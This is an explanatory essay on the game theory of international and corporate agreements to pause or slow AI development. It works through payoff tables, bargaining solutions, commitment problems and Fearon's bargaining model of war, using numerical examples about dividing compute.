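# Bargaining and commitment problems in agreements to restrain AI development

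## What an agreement to restrain AI would be, and the game theory needed to judge it

In an agreement to restrain AI, states or companies accept limits on building more capable AI systems on condition that others do too. The limits may take the form of a pause, which halts work for a set time or until some condition is met, or a slowdown, in which work continues more slowly than the parties could manage. In 2026 such proposals came from inside the AI industry as well as from its critics. They face an old problem that is not specific to AI. Each party may prefer that everyone slow down and still have good reason to doubt that the others will. Economists and political scientists study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide.

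### Two governments, several companies

Suppose the United States and China consider a joint pause in AI development. The United States would give up the chance to lengthen its lead, China would give up the chance to close it, and both would go without the weapons and economic growth that the next models might have brought. So far they have agreed to much less. After a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, as Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*.

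An agreement would give both sides time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes them using it to work on unsolved technical safety problems and to help society adapt. Each would also be at less risk from the other rushing development, since a system that escapes its developers' control in one country can do damage in the other.

If one government cheated, no court or police force could make it stop. The injured government would have to punish the breach itself by racing again, cutting off trade or, in the extreme case, sabotage, and each of these would also harm the government that used it. Secret cheating would be worse, because it would go unpunished until someone noticed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty led by the same two countries, therefore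 makes assurance against hidden projects a key aim.

Several companies might consider slowing down together. In June 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In a common slowdown, each company would give up revenue from models it could have sold sooner, but would gain time for safety work without losing its place to a rival. Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

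Companies, unlike states, can ordinarily rely on courts to award damages when a partner breaks a contract. But a contract to slow AI development may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust statute, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explained that a court might class a coordinated pause as a restriction of output, which judges condemn without weighing the reasons for it. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for defection, would also prove to a court that competitors had made an agreement. Since courts do not as a rule enforce illegal contracts, the companies could face antitrust liability for an agreement they could not enforce against each other. The Associated Press (2026) has already reported on one antitrust suit over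 an alleged slowdown agreement, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, Felstead noted, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. A regulator could also punish developers that broke the law. But its authority would end at the border, and Anthropic held that a meaningful pause needs well-resourced labs in more than one country. Governments seeking such a pause would face the same problem the companies did.

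### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The players in a game are whoever makes the choices, in this case two governments, A and B. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, so if A puts a joint pause at 3 and a joint race at 1, A prefers the pause. Payoffs may cover anything the player cares about, including prestige or fear. Game theorists usually assume that players are rational in a fairly weak sense. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) calls an action rational if it gives the person choosing it the highest expected payoff given their beliefs. Those beliefs may be false, and a leader's payoffs may differ from what is good for the country.

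A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. For example, a government's strategy could be to pause, and start again if inspectors find an undeclared data centre. In the simplest games, a strategy is a single choice to pause or race.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. Two governments racing to develop AI are in a Nash equilibrium if each would only fall behind by stopping while the other continued. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) stress in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the concept identifies which outcomes are stable, but not which of them the players will reach.

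Much of the argument about AI agreements relies on two simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer joint restraint to joint defection. The table below gives party A's payoff first and party B's second.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B pauses and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both paused.

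The trust game, which many authors call the stag hunt or the assurance game, is the same except that a party that races alone gets 2 instead of 4.

| Trust game | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The lower number would be right if a lone racer bore so much of the danger from what it was building that winning was worth less to it than a shared pause. A's best reply to a pause would then be to pause, and its best reply to a race would still be to race. The game would have two Nash equilibria, with both sides pausing in one and both racing in the other.

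Journalists and researchers have applied both games to AI. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, on the grounds that any lab or country that slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as stag hunts. Which of the two games an actual AI race resembles is disputed, and the answer has important consequences, including whether talk is of any use.

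### What an unenforced promise can do

Suppose B promises to pause, but no court or penalty enforces the promise. The promise can change only A's estimate of what B will do. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B pausing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if A thinks B will pause with probability *p*, pausing gives A an expected payoff of 3*p*. Racing gives 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, which is better by exactly 1 for every value of *p*. A will therefore race even if B sincerely promises to pause and A believes it, because the promise changes only *p*.

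In the trust game, pausing still gives A 3*p*, but racing gives only 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Pausing is better whenever *p* is above one half. If A initially thinks the chance that B will pause is 0.4, it races, because racing gives 1.4 and pausing gives 1.2. If B's promise raises that estimate to 0.7, A pauses, because pausing gives 2.1 and racing gives 1.7. B has no reason to break its promise if it expects A to pause.

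Even here, a promise may fail. A government that secretly meant to race would also want its rival to pause, because it would then get 2 instead of 1, so it would make the same promise as an honest government. The promise alone therefore gives A little reason to believe it. Roussel and colleagues conclude that the outcome of the trust game depends on diplomatic trust and on how states signal their intentions. A signal that a cheat would find hard to imitate, such as opening data centres to inspectors, should count for more than a speech.

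Enforcement, meaning any arrangement that makes breaking an agreement worse for a party than keeping it, changes the payoffs. Suppose that a government which races while the other keeps the pause suffers a penalty worth 2. Its payoff falls from 4 to 2, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes the trust game. Any penalty above 1 would make pausing the best reply to a pause. Each party would still need to expect the other to comply, but that expectation could now be enough to make it comply too.

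### Threats, timing and patience

In both tables, the players choose at the same time. Real agreements unfold over time, and game theorists analyse them by backward induction, working out the last decision first and then reasoning back to the beginning. Suppose company A is to pause in January, and company B has promised to follow in February once it has seen A stop. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 4 for racing and 3 for pausing, so it will race even though A has paused. A can foresee this, so it never pauses. With the payoffs of the trust game, B gets 3 for pausing and 2 for racing, so it will follow, and A can safely lead by example.

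Backward induction also rules out empty threats. Suppose a pause is already in force between two governments, A and B, and is worth 3 to each. If B breaks it, A can resume its own work, which leaves A with 1 and B, because of its head start, with 4. Or A can attack B's data centres, which leaves both with −3. Suppose A threatens to attack, and B believes the threat and keeps the pause. This is a Nash equilibrium, because B would do worse by breaking the pause and A loses nothing by making a threat it never has to carry out. But if B did break the pause, A would prefer 1 to −3 and would not attack. If B thinks one step ahead, it will see this and break the pause, since that gives it 4 instead of 3.

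A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such cases. It is a Nash equilibrium in which every player's plan is also the best available from each later point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. The University of Helsinki lecture notes *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* describe the underlying principle as optimal behaviour from any point in the game onward. In the example, the pause that rests on A's threat fails this test, but it would pass if an attack left A better off than resuming the race. A credible commitment is a promise or threat that meets the same standard, because its maker will have reason to carry it out when the time comes.

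Patience also matters, because the gains from a breach tend to come early and the losses late, after the others have found out and stopped cooperating. Patience is measured by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff received one period later. A company with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 values 3 units of profit next year at 2.7 today, while one that fears going out of business before then might value them at 1.

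### Finding, dividing and keeping a deal

People who argue about whether AI restraint is possible often conflate three questions: whether there is any deal that all parties would prefer to no deal, how they would divide the gains, and whether they would keep the deal.

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, the political scientist James Fearon (1998) argued for separating the bargaining problem from the enforcement problem that follows it in almost every attempt at international cooperation. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and states that disagree about which is best must settle on one before they can enforce anything. International relations scholars had spent years asking which two-by-two game fitted trade or arms control, but a two-by-two table hides the choice among treaties because it has only one pair of payoffs for mutual cooperation.

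In the prisoner's dilemma above, the disagreement point, which is what each party gets while there is no agreement, is 1 each. A pause on equal terms gives each party 3. But a draft with different terms on when the pause starts, how much computing power each side may keep running or what would end the pause might give A 4 and B 2. B would still prefer that to 1. Both drafts are in the bargaining range, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal, but the parties can argue for years over which one to sign.

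How they divide the gains affects whether they keep the deal. If the terms are equal, B gains 1 from a breach that goes unanswered, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If the terms favour A, B gains 2. Fearon found the same pattern in a fuller model, where lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce because the side with the worse terms has more reason to renege. Expectations about whether a deal will last also affect the bargaining. Governments that expect no version of a deal to survive have no reason to bargain seriously, and may even concede generous terms that they never intend to observe.

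A commitment problem arises when a deal that all parties prefer fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it and the others know this. It calls for different remedies from a dispute over terms, which better terms might settle, or a lack of common interest, which inspection can't fix. Public statements seldom distinguish these problems. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supported slowing down but described a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is undesirable for one of the necessary parties, no deal exists that all of them prefer, but if it is merely infeasible, such a deal may exist but be hard to reach or keep. Roussel and colleagues quote an objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that blurs a similar distinction. It holds that a unilateral moratorium would give China a great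 advantage. That may be true, and it is the 0 in the corner of both tables, but it leaves open whether a joint moratorium would be worth having.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Pure theory is useful for showing what follows from a set of assumptions, and in particular which promises no one would have reason to keep. It is poor at predicting which of two opposing forces will be stronger. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) makes this point about firms that collude to raise prices. The temptation to cheat weakens a cartel while the profits from colluding sustain it, and theory alone cannot show which effect is stronger.

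Formal models of AI races add quantities such as the size of a lead or the harm from losing control. They can help identify which quantity would have to change for restraint to become rational, but their inputs are mostly judgements. Roussel and colleagues, for example, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. Studies of verification address how soon the parties could detect a breach and whether they could still respond. Some are engineering studies and others are themselves formal models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), for example, models how the growth of computing power during a pause shortens the time left to respond to a secret advance. Neither kind of study can establish that a government would admit inspectors.

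In laboratory experiments, people play games much like the ones above, and researchers can change one condition at a time. But the stakes are small, and the players are rarely national leaders. Evidence about high stakes has to come from the record of treaties and cartels, and Fearon's argument implies that this record is biased. If states negotiate seriously only where they expect enforcement to be manageable, existing treaties come disproportionately from cases where enforcement is easier. Good compliance with those treaties is therefore weak evidence that states would comply with one that is harder to enforce.

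The most direct evidence on this question is the conduct of AI companies and governments up to December 2026. Most of it is very recent, and much of it consists of statements by parties who are already bargaining and have reasons to sound more willing or less willing than they are.

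## How bargaining theory divides the gains from an agreement

Two AI developers that both want to slow down still have to decide how to divide the gains from an agreement. If they cap the total computing power, or compute, that they may use for training, each will want the larger share, but each may prefer even a small share to having no cap. Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties divide such gains. Its standard models give exact answers, most of which depend on how each party would fare without a deal.

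### Nash's problem and his axioms

The mathematician John Nash published the most influential of these models in 1950. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) reports that he had worked it out as an undergraduate, for a course in international economics, before he knew game theory existed.

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two people who could gain by cooperating in more than one way. It describes their situation by a disagreement point and a feasible set, which contains every pair of payoffs they could reach by agreement. Nash assumed that both people are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. They may also agree to toss a coin between two deals. This makes the feasible set convex, meaning every point on a straight line between two feasible points is also feasible.

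Nash asked what conditions, or axioms, a reasonable outcome should satisfy, without modeling the haggling that leads to it. He found that only one rule satisfies them all. Three of the four axioms that Kuhn and colleagues list are efficiency, symmetry and invariance. Efficiency means that the parties never settle for a deal when another would be better for both. Symmetry means that if the problem looks the same from both sides, they gain equally. Invariance means that the scale used to express each party's payoffs doesn't affect the deal. Like a temperature scale, a payoff scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, so multiplying all of one party's numbers by ten should not change the outcome.

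The last axiom is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties would choose a certain deal from a set, they should still choose it when some of the other deals become unavailable.

Nash proved that these axioms leave a single solution, the feasible deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(A's payoff − A's disagreement payoff) × (B's payoff − B's disagreement payoff)

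To prove this, we measure payoffs from the disagreement point, so that having no deal is worth 0 to each party, and find the deal with the largest product of payoffs. By invariance, we can rescale each party's payoffs so that this deal gives each of them exactly 1. No other feasible deal can then give the two parties more than 2 in total. If one did, a lottery that picked it with a small enough probability and the (1, 1) deal otherwise would have a product of expected payoffs above 1, so (1, 1) would not be the maximum.

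Now enlarge the feasible set to a big square that is symmetric about the diagonal and has one side along the line where the payoffs add up to 2. In this square, symmetry and efficiency together rule out everything except (1, 1). The original set is smaller but still contains (1, 1), so by independence the parties choose it there too.

### Dividing one unit of compute

Suppose an agreement lets developers A and B split one unit of compute, and each values its share in proportion to the share's size. Without an agreement, they race, which is costly and dangerous for both. But A is ahead, so it values racing the same as a 0.3 share, while B values it the same as a 0.1 share.

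If A gets *x*, B gets 1 − *x*, and the product of their gains is (*x* − 0.3)(0.9 − *x*). This is largest when *x* is 0.6, so A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4. The product is then 0.09, compared with 0.08 for an even split.

A quicker way to the same answer is to split the gain from a deal equally. The disagreement payoffs add up to 0.4, so a deal creates a gain of 0.6, and each party gets its disagreement payoff plus 0.3. Nash showed that the parties gain equally whenever they can use money as a common measure of their payoffs, but they may not when they swap things they value differently. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each on his own scale, and no other swap gives a higher product of the two gains. A treaty that exchanged access to chips for inspection rights would be closer to this case than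 to the division of a single unit.

Now suppose that an export control on chips makes racing worthless to B. B's disagreement payoff falls from 0.1 to 0, and the gain from a deal rises from 0.6 to 0.7. A now gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35. A's share has grown because B's prospects in a race are worse, even though A's own prospects are unchanged.

Each party can therefore gain by shifting the disagreement point before talks begin, for example by preparing for a race. Suppose each developer can spend 0.03 on extra data centres, which would make racing worth 0.1 more to it. The table gives A's final payoff and then B's, net of any spending on data centres.

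| Before the talks | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not build** | 0.60, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.42 |
| **A builds** | 0.62, 0.35 | 0.57, 0.37 |

Each developer does better by building, whatever the other does. When both build, they divide the permitted unit as they would have done anyway, and each ends up 0.03 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma over preparing for an agreement, and it arises even if both are certain to keep the agreement once they sign it. The prospect of talks can therefore speed up the race that both want to stop. In this example, that happens only if building uses up less than 0.05, the amount a developer gains from it in the talks.

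How much each party fears a race also affects the division. If B alone comes to think a race more dangerous, its disagreement payoff falls and it gets a smaller share. If both parties' disagreement payoffs fall by 0.1, to 0.2 and 0, they still divide the unit 0.6 to 0.4, but each gains more from the deal compared with having no deal. A developer that expects to negotiate therefore has some reason to play down dangers that threaten it in particular, but not dangers that threaten it and its rival equally.

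### The objection to independence

Independence is the most criticized of Nash's four axioms. Nash argued that if two rational people already agree on which deal is fair, they should be willing to rule out some of the other deals in advance without changing the outcome. Critics object that a deal nobody signs can still affect what each side can claim.

Suppose that in the compute example, with disagreement payoffs of 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B, B has too little electricity to run more than 0.4 of the unit. Nash's solution still gives 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, because that deal is still available. But B now gets the most it could get, while A gets only half of its greatest possible gain. A might reasonably say that B's claim has become weaker.

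In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced independence with an axiom of monotonicity. Roughly, if new possibilities let B get more than before at every payoff for A, and A's best possible payoff is unchanged, B should not end up with less. Nash's solution can violate this condition. Monotonicity and the other three axioms again leave only one rule, which gives each party the same fraction of its greatest possible gain.

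In the example, A could gain at most 0.6, by taking 0.9 of the unit and leaving B with 0.1. B could gain at most 0.3, because its electricity supply is limited. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party two thirds of its maximum gain, which is 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B, so A gets 0.7 of the unit and B gets 0.3. Without the electricity limit, both parties could gain at most 0.6 and the two solutions would give the same division.

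The choice of axiom affects what a party should do before talks. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, B could raise its share from 0.3 to 0.4 by building more power stations, although it already had enough electricity to run 0.4. Under Nash's solution, the same power stations would gain B nothing unless they also helped it in a race. Neither axiom is a finding about how governments or companies behave, and a single negotiation over AI probably could not show which fits better.

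### Threats

So far, circumstances have set the disagreement point. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the parties set it themselves through threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, describe his model as a two-stage game. Each party first chooses, independently, what it will do if there is no agreement. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains by Nash's 1950 rule.

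In the compute example, A's share is half the sum of 1 and the gap between A's disagreement payoff and B's. A therefore wants to widen the gap, even if doing so lowers its own disagreement payoff. Suppose A threatens to give its models away free if talks fail. This would reduce A's disagreement payoff from 0.3 to 0.2 and B's from 0.1 to −0.1. The gap would grow from 0.2 to 0.3, and A's share would rise from 0.6 to 0.65. B would look for threats that narrowed the gap again. Nash proved that this contest always has an equilibrium, and that all its equilibria give the parties the same payoffs.

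But if talks did fail, A would not want to give its models away, because it would get 0.2 by doing so instead of 0.3. B could work this out by backward induction and ignore the threat. Nash excluded this possibility by assumption. The economist John Harsanyi explained in the seminar published by Kuhn and colleagues that Nash's cooperative games are those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats.

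Threats are more believable if the parties can act on them while they are still talking. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a long-running game than in Nash's static one. In their 2007 model, two parties collect payoffs in every period until they agree, and there is a small chance that either of them is a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. A rational party can get almost all of the share that Nash's threat model would give it by imitating a stubborn type that demands exactly that share and carries out its threat in every period until the other side gives in. If a developer's best threat were to race, this strategy would mean racing hard throughout the talks.

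That result relies on contracts that bind the parties for the rest of the game. Abreu and Pearce note that without such contracts, so many different expectations about the future can be self-fulfilling that a party's small chance of being stubborn no longer determines how the gains are divided. AI developers and governments may have no such contracts, so the theory is much less useful for predicting their shares.

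### Alternating offers

In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the haggling itself. A proposes how to split one unit with B. If B accepts, the game ends with that split. If B refuses, B makes a proposal one period later, which A may accept or refuse, and they keep alternating with no fixed limit. They get nothing until they agree, so the only disadvantage of refusing is delay.

Let δ₁ be A's discount factor and δ₂ be B's. Let *x* be the share A gets when it is A's turn to propose, and *y* the share B gets when it is B's turn. If B refuses A's offer, it can expect *y* one period later, which is worth δ₂*y* today. A therefore offers B exactly δ₂*y* and keeps the rest:

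*x* = 1 − δ₂*y*

By the same reasoning, B offers A exactly δ₁*x* when it is B's turn:

*y* = 1 − δ₁*x*

Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − δ₂ + δ₁δ₂*x*, and so

*x* = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

With discount factors of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, A gets 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71, and B gets about 0.29. B accepts at once because if it refused, it would get about 0.36 one period later, which is worth about 0.29 today.

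Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. Many other divisions are Nash equilibria, but they rely on empty threats. For example, A might announce that it will never take less than 0.95. But if B offered 0.9, A would accept, because waiting a period would get it at most 0.95, which is worth 0.855 today.

In this model, bargaining power comes from patience. *Bargaining and Time Preferences* (Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2020) confirmed this in a laboratory experiment. A developer with large cash reserves could wait, but a company that must sell a new model soon to pay its debts would be in a weak position, and so would a president who wanted a treaty before leaving office.

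Making the first proposal also helps. If B proposed first in the example, A would get about 0.64 instead of 0.71. This advantage comes from the delay between offers. If the discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 are yearly and the parties make offers every month, A gets about 0.682 when it goes first and 0.676 when B does. As the delay shrinks towards zero, both figures approach 0.68.

Kim and colleagues explain that if the parties are equally patient, their shares approach one half as offers become more frequent, which is Nash's solution when disagreement is worth nothing to either side. If one party is more patient, the result is a weighted version of Nash's solution, in which the more patient party's gain counts for more in the product. Two very different approaches lead to the same formula, which is a good reason to take it seriously as a benchmark.

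In Rubinstein's model the parties agree immediately, but real negotiations often drag on. Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, modified his model so that in each period without agreement, the parties play a game that determines what they earn in that period. If they are patient enough, the model can have many equilibria, and in some of them agreement comes late even though both parties are rational and fully informed. Developers that continue to train and sell models while they negotiate are in this kind of situation, so Rubinstein's prediction of immediate agreement should carry little weight in their case.

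### Leaving the talks for good

A party's outside option is what it can get by leaving the negotiation for good. It affects a deal differently from the disagreement point.

Suppose A and B would divide the gains 0.6 and 0.4, as before, and a larger company offers to buy B for a price worth 0.35 to B's owners. B may threaten to leave the talks and accept, but the threat is empty because B already expects 0.4 from a deal with A, so the division stays the same. If the buyer raises its price to 0.45, A has to match it, so B gets 0.45 and A gets 0.55. The outside option is the least B will accept, so it changes the division only when it is worth more than B would get anyway.

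Treating the first offer of 0.35 as B's disagreement payoff would be a serious mistake, because the parties would then appear to be splitting a gain of 0.35 on top of their disagreement payoffs, and B would seem entitled to 0.525.

Ray and Vohra (2024) found a similar distinction in bargaining among several parties, where some can threaten to make a separate deal. In their solution, as in Nash's, parties measure their gains from the disagreement point, and a separate deal only sets a minimum for what the parties to it must receive. If two of three developers could do well from a pause without the third, an agreement among all three would have to give them at least as much as that pause would, but they would not receive a share of the gains on top of that amount.

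Two rival governments may have no meaningful outside option, because if they race throughout their talks, walking out only continues the race. The results they expect from that race still matter a great deal, because they form the disagreement point. A government that wanted better terms would have to improve its own position in the race or worsen its rival's, and walking out would do neither.

### The advantage of tying one's own hands

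In all these models, a party does better if it has more to fall back on or can wait longer. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that a party may also do better by having fewer choices. When many deals would suit both sides, each would rather concede than have no deal, and each knows this about the other, so a party that has visibly made itself unable to concede has the advantage.

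In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller knows about the bet, and it may fail if the seller can pay the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

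A government's negotiator likewise has a firm position if the law limits what he may concede and the legislature will not meet in time to change it. National representatives also make public statements before talks to stir up opinion that would punish any concession. Schelling pointed out that the two sides may not be equally able to make such commitments, since public opinion may constrain a democratic government and a totalitarian one to different degrees.

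In the compute example, suppose A's legislature forbids any deal that gives A less than 0.8. B then accepts 0.2, because it would get only 0.1 without a deal. But suppose B's leaders have meanwhile staked their careers on getting at least 0.5. The two demands add up to 1.3, which is more than the total of 1, so no deal can meet both. A is left with 0.3 and B with 0.1, and they lose the 0.6 that an agreement would have added.

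Two sides can fail to reach a deal even if neither is foolish. Schelling imagined two people who bargain by letter, where an offer binds its writer as soon as he signs it but the other person learns of it only when it arrives. Each wants to commit first, because the first commitment wins. If their letters cross in the post, both are already bound and there is no sale. This risk gives each of them a reason to hold back, but committing first is still an advantage.

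Once they are deadlocked, both sides would like to undo their commitments, but they will disagree about how, because each way leads to a different division. Schelling suggested helping an opponent to reinterpret a pledge so that a concession seems consistent with it. B's leaders might say, for instance, that they had promised half of all new chips, not half of all compute. Vague pledges are easier to reinterpret, but they are also weaker commitments.

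### What the models take for granted

The compute example also assumes that the parties can divide the gains as finely as they like. Some parts of an AI agreement would be indivisible, such as which company stops first. Schelling illustrates this kind of problem with neighbours who each think a scout troop is worth 8 hours a week of their time, but one person has to do the whole 10-hour job. The others can solve this by compensating whoever does it. But he notes that between competing firms, compensation may be evidence of illegal collusion, so the firms might have to accept a deal with smaller total gains.

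The larger omission is what happens after the parties agree. Nash wrote in his 1953 paper that the agreement "should be assumed to be enforceable". Rubinstein's game ends when one party accepts an offer, and the parties then receive their shares automatically. According to Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009), the game theorist Reinhard Selten observed in 1964 that cooperative game theory had assumed away Schelling's question of how people commit themselves to promises and threats.

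Dropping this assumption can eliminate every deal in the example. Any division that gives A between 0.3 and 0.9 leaves both parties at least as well off as in a race. But suppose that B could get 0.45 by signing, running a hidden data centre and racing once A found out, and that A could get 0.62 in the same way. Each would keep only a deal that gave it at least that much. Together they would need 1.07, and there is only one unit to divide, so no division would give both a reason to comply, however well they bargained.

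Schelling observed that the right to be sued is one of a corporation's legal privileges, because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or make a contract. Someone making a promise needs to give the other party a way to enforce it, whereas the house buyer making a tactical commitment needs one that the seller cannot release him from. AI developers and rival governments that cannot rely on a court would need another way to let each other enforce their promises.

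## Why rational rivals can fail to make a deal that both prefer

In the compute example, the chance to cheat with a hidden data centre ruled out every deal, although both developers would have gained from one that they kept. Political scientists have long studied the same kind of failure in war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) begins with the puzzle of why wars happen even though leaders can see in advance that a deal would be better for both sides. Fighting harms both sides, so whatever division of the stakes a war would eventually produce, both would do better to agree on that division beforehand.

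Some leaders are irrational, and others enjoy the gains from a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. Fearon thought both problems were important, but he set them aside to find out whether war could occur without them. If it can, good judgement and good intentions may not be enough to stop an AI race either.

### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1 to each of them, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and B does with probability 1 − *p*. Whoever wins, the war does damage worth *a* to A and *b* to B. A can therefore expect *p* − *a* from a war, and B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*.

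A deal that gives *x* to A leaves 1 − *x* for B. A prefers it to war if *x* is more than *p* − *a*. B prefers it if 1 − *x* is more than 1 − *p* − *b*, which is the same as *x* being less than *p* + *b*. Both therefore prefer any deal in the range

*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

The width of this range is *a* + *b*, the total cost of the war, so if fighting costs anything, both sides always prefer some deal to war. In Fearon's example, two parties dispute $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning it all. War is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

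Being stronger is not in itself a reason to fight. Suppose each side would lose 0.2 of the disputed value by fighting. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the range of shares for A that both sides prefer to war moves from between 0.3 and 0.7 to between 0.5 and 0.9. A can expect better terms, but the range is as wide as before.

Fearon measures the damage from fighting relative to the value of what the parties are fighting over. If the prize grows and the damage does not, *a* and *b* shrink and so does the range. Advanced AI could have this effect if governments expected it to bring dominance. It could have the opposite effect if they thought fighting or racing over it might destroy everyone.

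### Private information

The parties may not know where the range is. If both sides in the $100 dispute are certain they would win, each expects $80 from a war, and no split can give them both that much. But they can't both be right, and rational leaders would know this. They could compare what they know about their armies and agree on an estimate of each side's chances. Fearon concluded that a lack of information cannot explain war unless something also stops the parties from sharing what they know.

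Rational rivals can fail to make a deal that both prefer because each side can gain by misrepresenting what it knows. Suppose A and B are evenly matched, and war would lower A's payoff by 0.1 and B's by either 0.1 or 0.3. Only B knows which. A makes a single demand, and if B refuses, they fight. B will accept a demand of 0.6 in either case, but it will accept 0.8 only if war would lower its payoff by 0.3. Let *q* be the probability A assigns to that case. Demanding 0.8 gives A an expected payoff of 0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*), which is better than a certain 0.6 whenever *q* is above one half. If *q* is 0.7, A demands 0.8 and accepts a 30% chance of a war that neither side wants.

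If B tries to prevent this by announcing that its costs are low, A learns nothing, because B would announce the same thing if its costs were high. Fearon showed that in a game of this kind, announcements that cost nothing to make change neither A's demand nor the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

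Sometimes a party can't reveal its strength without losing it. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence and knew how far its army had improved. But Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, the plan might no longer have worked. A state can make its warnings more believable by mobilising troops, since a less determined state would be afraid to do it, but such signals are convincing partly because they make war more likely.

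AI developers have similar secrets. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on Fearon's theory, points out that outsiders can estimate a data centre's capacity from satellite images but can hardly tell what algorithms it runs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise, so two governments might each expect to win a war. Like Japan, a developer with a secret breakthrough would deserve better terms in a negotiation, but proving this might mean giving the breakthrough away.

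Some analysts conclude that more openness would make an AI race safer. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have.

But better information does not always bring peace. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, observed that in the standard models of private information, a fully informed state would always rather concede enough to satisfy its rival than fight. Britain in the 1930s, however, made concessions to Hitler while unsure what he wanted, and became more willing to fight as it grew more certain. Similarly, if inspectors confirmed that a rival was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, a state might become more willing to fight.

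### Stakes that nobody can divide

Some stakes seem impossible to share. For example, only one country can be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. If any deal would leave one side with nothing, that side may prefer to fight.

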